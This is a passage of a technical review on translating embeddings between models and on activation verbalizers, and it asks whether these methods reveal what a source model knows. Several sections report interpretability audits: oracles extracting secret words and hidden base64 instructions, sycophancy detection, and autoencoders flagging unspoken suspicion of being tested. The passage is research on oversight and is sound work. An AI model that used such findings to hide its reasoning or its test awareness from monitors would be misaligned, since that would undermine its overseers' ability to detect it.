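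In the six directions between BERT-based encoders, however, leaving the embedding unchanged (the identity map) succeeded at least 99% of the time, presumably because these encoders inherited their coordinates from BERT. The real test is the other 14 directions, where the identity map and optimal transport, a family of methods for matching two sets of points, both had a success rate of zero. Optimal transport failed even though Jha and colleagues gave it embeddings of the same texts.

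This difference barely shows in cosine similarity. When translating from GTR to E5, vec2vec and optimal transport both produced embeddings with an average cosine of 0.83 to the correct one, but vec2vec found the right text 84% of the time and optimal transport never did. As with similarities to anchors, every cosine is high because all the vectors share a common component.

Vec2vec was less accurate on medical records, scoring between 1% and 60% when the encoders had different backbones. Unfamiliar vocabulary may be one cause, but medical records also resemble one another, which makes the right one harder to pick out. The identity map's results support the second explanation. It leaves the embedding unchanged and isn't trained on any text, but its accuracy for Stella to E5 still dropped from 99% to 59%. Vec2vec did worse on the records than the identity map in all four directions between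 E5 and the other two BERT-based encoders. For GTE to E5, for example, vec2vec scored 54% and the identity map scored 98%.

Translation to and from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, worked with some models but not others. Accuracy was 72% from CLIP to Granite, but zero in both directions between CLIP and GTE.

Training was also unreliable. In a test with 15 random starts for a pair of unrelated encoders, only three runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, and the main results are the best of several starts. This instability weakens the evidence from the ablations, in which Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method. Accuracy from GTE to GTR fell from 91% to zero when they removed the distance term, the cycle term, both terms, the latent discriminators, or the tuned settings. Judging by their count of trained models, they seem to have run each variant only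 once. If every run had a one-in-five chance of success regardless of its components, all five variants would fail about a third of the time.

Even so, the result points to a general privacy risk, because someone who obtains a database of embeddings could recover information about the underlying texts without access to the encoder.

### Was the nonlinearity needed?

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a linear map and no adversarial training. The method centres each encoder's embeddings and scales them to length 1. It then groups each set into 20 clusters and looks for the matching that best preserves the similarities between clusters, as in the square example but with cluster centres in place of single texts. The two sets contain different texts, so single texts can't be matched, but the sets should cover similar themes and therefore have similar clusters.

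Dar uses the matched centres as anchors and describes every embedding by its similarities to them. The method repeats the clustering 30 times to average out bad matches, then pairs each source embedding with the mean of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other set. A rotation fitted to these artificial pairs gives a rough map, which the method refines over 50 to 100 rounds. Each round converts the embeddings, finds their nearest neighbours again, fits a new rotation and averages it with the old matrix. Because of this averaging, the final matrix is only approximately a rotation.

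The table shows how often each method found the right text, for five of the 20 directions.

| Direction | Identity | Optimal transport | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

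The linear method, mini-vec2vec, did at least as well as vec2vec in 18 of the 20 directions. It used about 26,000 texts per encoder instead of a million and finished in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar used the vec2vec scores from the original paper and did not rerun the method. For GTR and GTE, mini-vec2vec often settled on a worse solution with about 90% accuracy, and Dar raised the number of clusters to 30 to make this rarer. Without some correct pairs to test on, it would be hard to notice that the change was needed.

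So nonlinearity was not necessary for identifying the right text, and it may have made the search harder. If a linear map sends the corner (1, 1) to some corner, it must send (−1, −1) to the opposite one. This leaves only eight of the 24 matches, the same eight that preserve distances. Requiring the map to be linear therefore rules out, before training begins, the matches that vec2vec's distance term penalizes. A nonlinear map might still bring the converted vectors closer to their targets. We can't tell from the published cosines, because Dar removed the common component before computing them and Jha and colleagues did not.

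The adversarial term can also mislead interpretability work by adding information that the source vectors do not contain. Suppose the receiving encoder records whether a text is a question and the source encoder does not. A map fitted to pairs by least squares would give every text the average value on this feature. A discriminator could detect that the translated vectors lack the usual variation, so training rewards the translator for marking some texts as questions and others as statements. The cycle term does not prevent this, because the reverse translator can ignore the mark. The translated vectors would then look realistic despite the invented detail. A rotation between spaces of equal width invents no information, but it has to send some source direction to the question direction, and a reader could mistake that unrelated content for a sign of whether the text is a question.

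### Matching by overlap, and matching images to captions

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search for a rotation without forming clusters. They scale all vectors to length 1, so that the points lie on a sphere, and turn one set until it overlaps the other as much as possible. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between the rotated source point i and the target point j, their method maximises the average over all i and j of

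exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

A point adds much to the score only when it lands near points of the other set, and σ determines how near it must be. The search can get stuck in a poor position, so they ran it from 50 random starts and kept the rotation with the highest score.

They tested the method by stitching together pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the stitched model classified 96.6% correctly, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted to 1,024 known pairs. The figures were 72.8% and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and 31.2% and 34.5% on CIFAR-100. These results measure functional fidelity. The task was easier than vec2vec's in one respect, because both sets of activations appear to come from the same 1,024 images, with only the matching withheld. With ten classes, a map may also need to do little more than match ten clusters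 correctly. For CLIP embeddings and word vectors, the method often still needed known pairs.

*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* goes further and matches images to text. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (October 2026) start with mini-vec2vec's cluster matching but use a better solver. They then alternate between pairing individual points one to one and refitting a rotation. Their score is the average share of candidates that lie closer to the converted vector than the correct candidate does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

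Their method averaged 0.154 over 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, tested on the captioned photographs of MS COCO. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and vec2vec was mostly close to chance. With 5,000 candidate captions, a score of 0.154 means about 770 wrong captions would typically be closer than the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scores 0.0006. The unpaired map is therefore coarse, but it still carries meaning. When Schnaus and colleagues used it to assign photographs to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it was right 47% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the images and captions came from different datasets, the average score worsened to 0.236, but the method still worked for most combinations, so it does not depend on a hidden one-to-one pairing.

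Schnaus and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on text encoders with Natural Questions. Averaged over random starts, vec2vec scored 0.41, which is not far from chance, and mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003. The vec2vec result agrees with the low rate of successful runs that Jha and colleagues reported, and it shows how much their main results depend on choosing the best start.

### What a few pairs add

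A small number of known pairs can remove the ambiguity that symmetry leaves. In *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data*, Yacobi, Talmon and colleagues (2025) combine a few pairs with many unpaired examples. For each model separately, they build a graph that connects similar examples and define a random walk along its connections. The leading eigenvectors of the walk's transition matrix give each example new coordinates, which place examples close together if the walk moves easily between them. If the same examples are similar in both models, their coordinates should agree too.

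Eigenvectors have no fixed sign, however, so ten coordinates leave at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally valid versions. In the ideal case a single pair with no zero coordinates would fix all ten signs. Real coordinates are noisy and can also differ by a rotation, so Yacobi and colleagues use the pairs to find the directions that correlate best between the two models. A small network with a skip connection then corrects what remains. It learns from unpaired examples by reducing the maximum mean discrepancy,

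mean κ(x, x′) − 2 mean κ(x, y) + mean κ(y, y′)

where κ is a measure of similarity and x and y are now the new coordinates of examples from the two models. With a suitable κ, this quantity is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

With 100 pairs and 10,000 unpaired examples from MS COCO, retrieval was over 250% better than with contrastive learning, the usual training method for image-text models, on the same 100 pairs. That is a weak baseline, since contrastive learning normally uses millions of pairs. Schnaus and colleagues compared several methods on one vision model and one language model. Even with 1,000 pairs, the spectral method did not match the score their own method got with no pairs. Other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match it. With 1,000 pairs, an ordinary rotation fitted to the pairs did nearly as well as their method, so the unpaired data helped mainly when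 pairs were very scarce.

### Do models converge on a common geometry?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the internal spaces of different models grow more alike as models and datasets get larger, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Jha and colleagues defend a stronger version. They conjecture that networks with the same training objective and type of data converge on a universal latent space, and that a translation between them can therefore be learned without pairs.

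The success of mini-vec2vec is better evidence for this than that of vec2vec, because a linear map can do little to create a resemblance that was not already there. But the evidence covers a narrow range of models. All five encoders learned to give similar texts similar vectors, so their training directly shaped the distances that these methods match. Identifying the topic may also be nearly enough to pick the right text from 8,192 passages on varied subjects.

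Schnaus and colleagues cite two critical papers from 2026, by Gröger and colleagues and by Koepke and colleagues, and call the extent of convergence unclear. They report that vision and language models agree mainly on broad clusters, and often not on the nearest neighbours within a cluster. According to Schnaus and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues attribute this to information that each type of data contains and the other lacks. For example, a photograph shows the exact position of every object, which a caption rarely does.

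Some pairs of models are also much more similar than others. Schnaus and colleagues measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among examples in one model with those among the same examples in the other. Across pairs of models from seven scientific domains, this measure explained 69% of the variance in how well their unpaired method worked, and spaces with different geometries could not be aligned.

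That measure requires pairs, and Schnaus and colleagues know of no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough. Narayanaswamy and colleagues are more optimistic, because high overlap scores went with good alignments in their experiments. Their score is useful for choosing among random starts when some rotation is known to work, but it cannot show that the best-fitting rotation is the right one. The mirror-image figure with the displaced fifth text, for example, would get a perfect score. A researcher therefore needs at least a few pairs to check the result.

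### From whole texts to single tokens

An encoder produces one vector per text, while a language model has an activation at every layer and every token. Ordinary language models are trained on their predictions, not on the distances between their activations, so two models could make similar predictions even if their activation spaces are stretched differently. A few outlier dimensions can dominate those distances, as Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia. Activations also vary with the current word and its position. An unpaired method might match these large, regular patterns correctly but misplace the smaller differences that carry the meaning of the sentence.

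None of the closest experiments on unpaired translation inserts a single token's translated activation into another language model. Narayanaswamy and colleagues converted internal activations and ran the later layers on them, but in image classifiers with few classes. Schnaus and colleagues used the generative language model Qwen3-8B, but they represented each caption by averaging over the tokens it generated, and they tested retrieval and classification. Good retrieval scores for whole texts are weak evidence that inserting a single token's activation would work, since Zhang and Xin's linear map failed at this even with exact pairs and a high R².

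Researchers who have both language models can run them on the same text to get as many pairs as they need, at least if the tokenizers agree, so they would rarely choose an unpaired method for its accuracy. Its value would be in testing how similar the models are, because a rotation found without pairs cannot have learned from paired examples that texts about France go with "Paris". If such a rotation predicted the receiving model's activations on held-out text nearly as well as a rotation fitted to pairs, the two models would have to arrange those activations in much the same way.

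## What happens when a language model does the translating?

A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them. It is more flexible than any of the maps considered so far and comes with more auxiliary data. A fitted matrix can link France with Paris only if its training texts do, but a verbalizer has already learned that link in pretraining, along with most other facts a researcher might ask about. It can therefore state these facts even when the activation doesn't encode them.

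### Training a model to read activations

Patchscopes inserts activations into a receiving model without training that model to read them. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the receiving model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task also called LatentQA. The training method is Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT).

The training examples are artificial conversations that begin with a system prompt, an instruction that tells the assistant, for instance, to talk like a pirate. The source model reads the conversation, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15. They insert these vectors, one per token, at the first layer of the verbalizer and add a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training then adjusts the verbalizer's weights to reduce

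−Σₜ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, q, H)

where H is the list of inserted activations, q is the question and a₁, a₂, … are the tokens of the correct answer. In some examples the activations come only from the user's message. The words of the instruction are then missing from H, so the verbalizer has to use whatever traces of the instruction the source model's attention layers carried forward.

With the earlier maps, researchers fitted f to suit a fixed receiving model. LIT leaves the vectors unchanged and fits the receiving model to them, so the conversion from activation to words is as nonlinear as the verbalizer itself. Its loss, like any based on labels, rewards a correct answer no matter which model supplied the content.

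Training makes a large difference in practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues put activations from a middle-to-late layer into a copy of the source model with no further training, in the place where a word's input vector would normally go. The copy produced nonsense because it had never received such vectors as input.

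### A baseline that saw only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether the tests that verbalizers had passed could also be passed without activations. One standard test covers six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. For example, the source model reads the fragment "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the verbalizer has to name the country the dish comes from. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens.

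The source model and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Llama 3 below) or Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. For the baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the fragment and the question as text, without any activations.

On Llama 3, LIT and the baseline both averaged 0.64. On Ministral, the baseline averaged 0.68 and LIT 0.61. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 on Llama 3 and 0.27 on Ministral, even though the researchers inserted the activation at every layer of the receiving model in turn and counted a question as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer. Patchscopes' scores were also unstable. Running the same Llama 3 experiment in a different order raised its average from 0.38 to 0.49.

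For Llama 3, LIT reliably beat the baseline on two of the six relations, an athlete's sport and an athlete's position. The scoring may explain this, because training taught the LIT verbalizer to answer briefly, while the baseline sometimes didn't reach the answer within 20 tokens.

LIT did use the activations, even though the averages were equal. It never saw the fragment, so it must have learned from the activations that the text was about paella. But either model could have supplied the word "Spain". The two were copies with the same knowledge, so we cannot tell from a high score on this test which one did.

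Li and colleagues then checked how much of the text the activations preserve. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to recover the input from the activations at layer 15. Given the activations at all tokens, it recovered the fragments almost word for word, with a BLEU score (a measure of shared word sequences) of 95 out of 100. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 the recovered text instead of the original. The table shows the share of correct answers.

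| Method | Currency | Country of dish | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Company | Constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Original text | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Recovered text | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

A verbalizer that only recovered the text and then answered from its own knowledge would therefore score as well as LIT. LIT may do more than this, but its scores on this test are not evidence that it does.

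A single activation preserves much less of the text, and the recovery model fills the gaps. One recovery model turned the fragment "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and another turned it into a sentence about a team moving to the Toyota Center in 2007. Both versions kept the kind of event but named the wrong place. Answers based on such text averaged about 0.3 at best. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with its many attempts, but only about 0.1 when the researchers inserted the layer-15 activation at a single layer.

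### When the two models know different things

To find out which model supplies the facts, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people who each have a country, a sport, a board game and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. With the help of other language models, they wrote 500 short biographies and interviews per person, and trained the source model, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. They then gave the source model only "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer had to report the person's attributes.

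The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and plays cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and goes skiing. The fantasy version uses invented words, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The scores below are averages over the six attributes, and the text-only column again shows the scores of an ordinary model that was given the name but no activations.

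| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the original biographies but only 3% of the time on the shuffled ones. On the shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes more often than the ones the source model had learned. It had evidently recognised the name and guessed a typical country instead of reading the country from the source model. Patchscopes did best on the shuffled sports and board games, and Li and colleagues attribute this to its many attempts at categories with few common answers.

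The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. A verbalizer that has never seen the word "Zephyrball" would have to spell it out from the activations, and it might fail even if the source model had clearly represented the sport. The shuffled version is a fairer test because it uses only words the verbalizer has seen. A low score there could still mean that the fact was missing from the activations, since a model may retrieve a person's favourite drink only when the text requires it, which "My name is" doesn't.

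Li and colleagues then gave the verbalizer the knowledge it had lacked by training it on a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, before applying LIT. It scored between 0.15 and 0.33 on the six attributes when reading a source model trained on the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.45 when reading the original Llama 3, which had no information about these people. A faithful reading of the original Llama 3 would have scored zero.

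LIT averaged 0.24 across the attributes when the source model had learned the facts and 0.27 when it had not. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. Whether the source model had learned the facts therefore made no measurable difference in this experiment. Some correct answers may have been lucky, since guessing among ten or fewer values succeeds at least a tenth of the time, but those guesses also come from the verbalizer. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on the activations of the source model that had learned the facts, so the facts may have been hard to find there by any method.

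### Reading a model from another family

A copy of the source model starts out with the same internal coordinates, so most of the translation is already done. To test a verbalizer without this advantage, Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral to read Llama 3's activations. Activations in the two models have the same length, so the researchers could insert Llama 3's vectors directly into Ministral.

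On the six kinds of facts, the Ministral verbalizer scored between 0.00 and 0.20 at source layer 15. The Llama verbalizer scored between 0.30 and 0.83 at the same layer, and between 0.41 and 0.84 when its scores were averaged over layers 1 to 15.

The Ministral verbalizer's wrong answers were fluent. For the paella fragment, its answer was that the dish came from Japan, and for a fragment about a battalion in Vietnam, that a new species of butterfly came from Australia. Its answers were adequate on questions about an assistant's tone or manner, which were like those in its training data. It had learned to translate the kind of activation it was trained on. The affine maps of Armstrong and colleagues similarly worked on the kind of question they were fitted on and failed on the other kind.

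In the same experiment, Patchscopes with an affine map fitted from Llama 3 to Ministral averaged 0.08, and so did LIT. The trained verbalizer therefore did no better across model families than the affine map on this test, although both scores are too low to show much about what either method could achieve. The researchers reused the training settings for Llama and acknowledge that better training might help.

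### Facts that only the source model has

The most convincing reply to these results would be a verbalizer that reports something absent from both the prompt and its own training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases with verbalizers, which they call oracles, trained on more varied data than LIT was. They trained each oracle on the activations of an ordinary chat model, then used it to read copies of that model that had been further trained to have a secret or a new disposition. The oracle started from the ordinary model and saw no activations from the altered copies in training, so it could not have learned the secret in advance.

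The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. The first two were the LatentQA questions about system prompts and yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. The third task was to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. It also gives the oracle a lot of practice at recovering text, a skill that makes ordinary test scores hard to interpret.

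The oracle receives its vectors after its second layer. At each marked position, an activation v is rescaled and added to the activation h that is already there:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Rescaling v = (0, 20) to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). Starting with v = (0, 2) gives the same result. The rescaling lets one oracle take vectors from many layers, but it discards any information the source model stored in a vector's length.

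Three tests used models trained to keep secrets. In one of them, Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints towards a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best existing interpretability method was right 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the oracle read something from the source model, because chance would rarely produce the right word and neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the secret.

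The other two tests are less clear. In one, the source model had learned to assume that the user was a man or a woman, so guessing would be right half the time. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions reached 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. In the other test, Llama-3.3-70B followed a hidden instruction written in base64, which encodes ordinary text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the instruction was in the prompt in coded form, so a capable oracle might recover the code and decipher it by itself.

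Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled PersonaQA test with 100 people. Three open models averaged about 14% after the full training and about 5% without any. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but adding training data made no clear difference there. These scores are higher than the 4% that LIT averaged on Li and colleagues' shuffled data, though the models and the exact data differed. The altered models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. When the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that their activations did not represent the facts very robustly.

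Dispositions were easier to recognise, at least roughly. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless tips on extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the trained and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt. An auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model, used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed. The agent scored 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with the advice. An existing method that also used activation differences did equally well, and methods without access to activations did slightly worse.

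These tests show that a verbalizer can convey privileged information. But each oracle began as a copy of the same model that the altered one was made from, so the tests do not show that the information survives translation between unrelated models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Belinda Li and others that a model explains its own computations better than a different model explains them.

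### How often do verbalizers invent?

A score of 21% on Taboo means that 79% of the answers were wrong. On PersonaQA, the oracles for the open models were wrong about 86% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess incorrectly and were not trained to express uncertainty. A researcher who doesn't know the secret therefore can't tell from the tone of an answer whether the oracle read it from the activations or made it up.

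*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on tasks unlike their training data. Many answers were so vague that no evidence could contradict them. When asked for more specific answers, the oracles confidently gave invented details. Text recovery could explain many of the apparent successes, and the oracles could sometimes answer from their own knowledge.

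Training data can lead a verbalizer to give vague answers or invent details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions ask for details that the activations do not make available. A verbalizer lowers its loss on such a question by giving a safe general answer or guessing a likely one. Bauer and colleagues replaced these questions with new ones about a model's written reasoning. Another language model split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

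This change raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Together with several smaller changes, it raised the score to 0.44. One of those changes was to supply activations from five neighbouring layers, which added 0.05, compared with 0.025 for the best single layer, so the extra layers helped this verbalizer slightly. The score on a test for invented details improved from 69% to 85%, but Bauer and colleagues say that their oracles still hallucinate frequently. Even after further training on narrow tasks, the oracles never outperformed simple linear probes at those tasks.

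They also warn that tests can make oracles look worse than they are. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, or telling users what they wanted to hear, the oracle answered "No" almost regardless of the activations, so its accuracy was 50%. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" tended to be higher in the sycophantic cases, and ranking the cases by this difference gave an AUROC of 0.83. On another task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score was higher than that of Qwen3-8B, which was given the full text and the same question. This result counts in the oracle's favour, because the baseline already had the text that an oracle could at best recover.

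An easy way to filter out invented answers is to ask the same question repeatedly. Without a filter, Bauer and colleagues measured 46.6% accuracy on Taboo, up from the earlier 21%. The increase may be because the oracle read one activation instead of the whole sequence, which also worked better on this task for Karvonen and colleagues. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers per question and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. The filter kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were correct, but it also discarded more than half of the correct answers.

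The filter works when inventions vary from one answer to the next, as random guesses at a secret word do. It would not catch an invention based on the verbalizer's own knowledge. For example, a verbalizer that associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan might answer "Pakistan" all ten times, even if the source model had learned that he comes from France.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes to reduce inventions by separating reading from answering. One model turns the activation into text without access to the question, and a second model answers the question from that text alone. This makes it easier to tell where an answer came from. If the text mentions France but not Paris, and the answer is "Paris", the second model supplied the capital. The first model can still invent things, as in the Emirates Stadium example. Because its training begins with reconstructing the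 input, it may also miss what the source model added to that input.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

To train a verbalizer on questions, researchers need correct answers, and they usually know these only for properties of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for answers with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of a verbalizer that turns an activation h into a description z and a reconstructor that turns the description back into a vector. Both start as copies of the source model, and training reduces the average of

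‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It produces several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. An additional penalty keeps the descriptions from drifting into unreadable text.

Before this stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to the activation. The descriptions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations at that point, and 60% to 80% after the full training. The researchers also found that the descriptions became more informative about properties such as a user's occupation.

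The reward no longer depends on a correct answer, so it gives the verbalizer no direct reason to add "Paris" when describing an activation that records only France. But it barely penalizes the addition either. Suppose a text mentions a royal dynasty, and the identity of the king accounts for 0.1% of the variance. A description that omits the king loses that 0.1%. If it names a king at random and the reconstructor treats the name as correct, it loses about 0.2%. Guessing instead of omitting the king would therefore lower the variance explained from, say, 70.0% to 69.9%, and the reconstructor can prevent this loss by learning to ignore such names.

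The errors fit this pattern. NLA descriptions sometimes included a mention of a specific king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the themes were usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

A description can also single out an activation without explaining it, because an odd detail can be enough to distinguish that activation from others even if the detail is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes its title from this distinction. Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method, provided early evidence for it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions led back to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time,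 yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing an NLA description could change what the source model writes. Claude Opus 4.6, the source model, had read a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both descriptions into vectors, then added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then finished the couplet with the new rhyme. This shows that the reconstructor had learned directions that the source model uses. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit", because adding a strong "mouse" direction might change the rhyme even without such a plan.

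One important use of NLAs is to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. The descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after researchers made the tests more realistic. But a verbalizer could produce the same pattern by recovering the text and inferring from it that the conversation looks like a test. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses another kind of unspoken knowledge, the native language of people who wrote essays in English. A model might infer this to predict the next word, but a verbalizer might also infer it from recovered text, so this test needs a text-only baseline too.

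In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduced the influence of the text by giving NLAs the difference between two models' activations. When a Taboo model and its original read the same prompt, subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what the prompt contributed to both. The NLAs' descriptions of these differences revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, including for models not used in training.

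## What does a successful translation prove about the source model?

If a verbalizer can recover the input text from an activation, it can answer questions about that text from its own knowledge. Any sufficiently flexible map between two networks could similarly recover the text and compute the target network's activation from it. Even a map that converts every activation perfectly may therefore reveal very little about the source model.

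### Recovering the text and running the receiver

Let s(x) be the source model's activation on a text x, and r(x) the receiving model's activation on the same text. Suppose the source model gives every text a different activation. Each activation then belongs to exactly one text, which we can call s⁻¹(h), and we can define the map

f(h) = r(s⁻¹(h))

This map recovers the text and then runs the receiving model on it. Since f(s(x)) = r(x), it has an R² of 1 on every text, including held-out texts. It uses the source activation only to identify the text, and everything else in its output comes from the receiving model.

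More generally, a perfect map exists whenever any two texts with the same source activation also have the same receiving activation. Otherwise it can't exist, because it would have to send one source activation to two different receiving activations. A perfect translation therefore proves that texts with different activations in the receiving model also have different activations in the source model, but it doesn't prove that the source model computed anything that the receiving activation represents.

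Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a standard transformer gives any two different prompts different activations at their last tokens. For two given prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability 1, and ordinary gradient descent preserves the separation.

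The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't strictly cover a model that rounds its numbers. But Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

They also showed that recovery is practical given the activations at every token. Their algorithm tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until the source model reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. They leave an efficient method for a single activation to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the problem has one correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently. Li and colleagues' recovery model came close to that answer.

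The theorem also holds for a transformer with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about France or Italy, but its activations for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" differ, so a flexible enough map could send them to a trained model's activations for Paris and Rome. A perfect score from such a map is therefore not evidence that the source model encodes these capitals.

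However, two different source activations can be very close together. If they are 0.001 apart and the matching receiving activations are 10 apart, the map has to magnify the difference 10,000 times. It will also magnify any noise, so a perfect map may exist in theory but be hard to learn or use.

### What a fixed map cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on every translator, however flexible. The mutual information I(X; H) is the average number of bits by which knowing H reduces our uncertainty about X. Let X be the text, H the source activation and Y = f(H) the converted vector, where f is fixed in advance. There are two ways to split the information that H and Y together carry about the text:

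I(X; H, Y) = I(X; H) + I(X; Y | H) = I(X; Y) + I(X; H | Y)

The term I(X; Y | H) is what Y adds for someone who already knows H. It is zero because H determines Y. The last term can't be negative, so

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; H)

By the data processing inequality, a map's output can't carry more information about the source text than the activation does, but it can still include details that the activation left open. Suppose a text is about France, Spain, Italy or Germany, each equally likely, so identifying the country takes 2 bits. The activation records only whether the country is one of the first two, which is 1 bit. A map could output "France" if it is and "Italy" if it isn't. This output carries 1 bit, as the inequality allows, but it names a specific country and is wrong half the time.

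The map can also add something correct. If the activation identifies France and the map adds "Paris", the output carries no extra information about the text, because the capital follows from the country. The link between the two is stored in the map's weights, which are the same for every text, so it does not count as information about the text under the inequality. If every text has a different activation, H already carries all the information about the text, and the inequality places no limit on what a map could output about it.

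The inequality is more useful for facts that vary independently of both the prompt and the translator, such as the secret words in the Taboo tests of Karvonen and colleagues. If a translator identifies such facts more often than chance, the activations must have carried information about them, provided the translator had no other source of information about the answer. Possible other sources include the receiving model's activations, which cross-attention also uses, and the researcher's question, which a verbalizer also receives.

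### A perfect score on an untrained network

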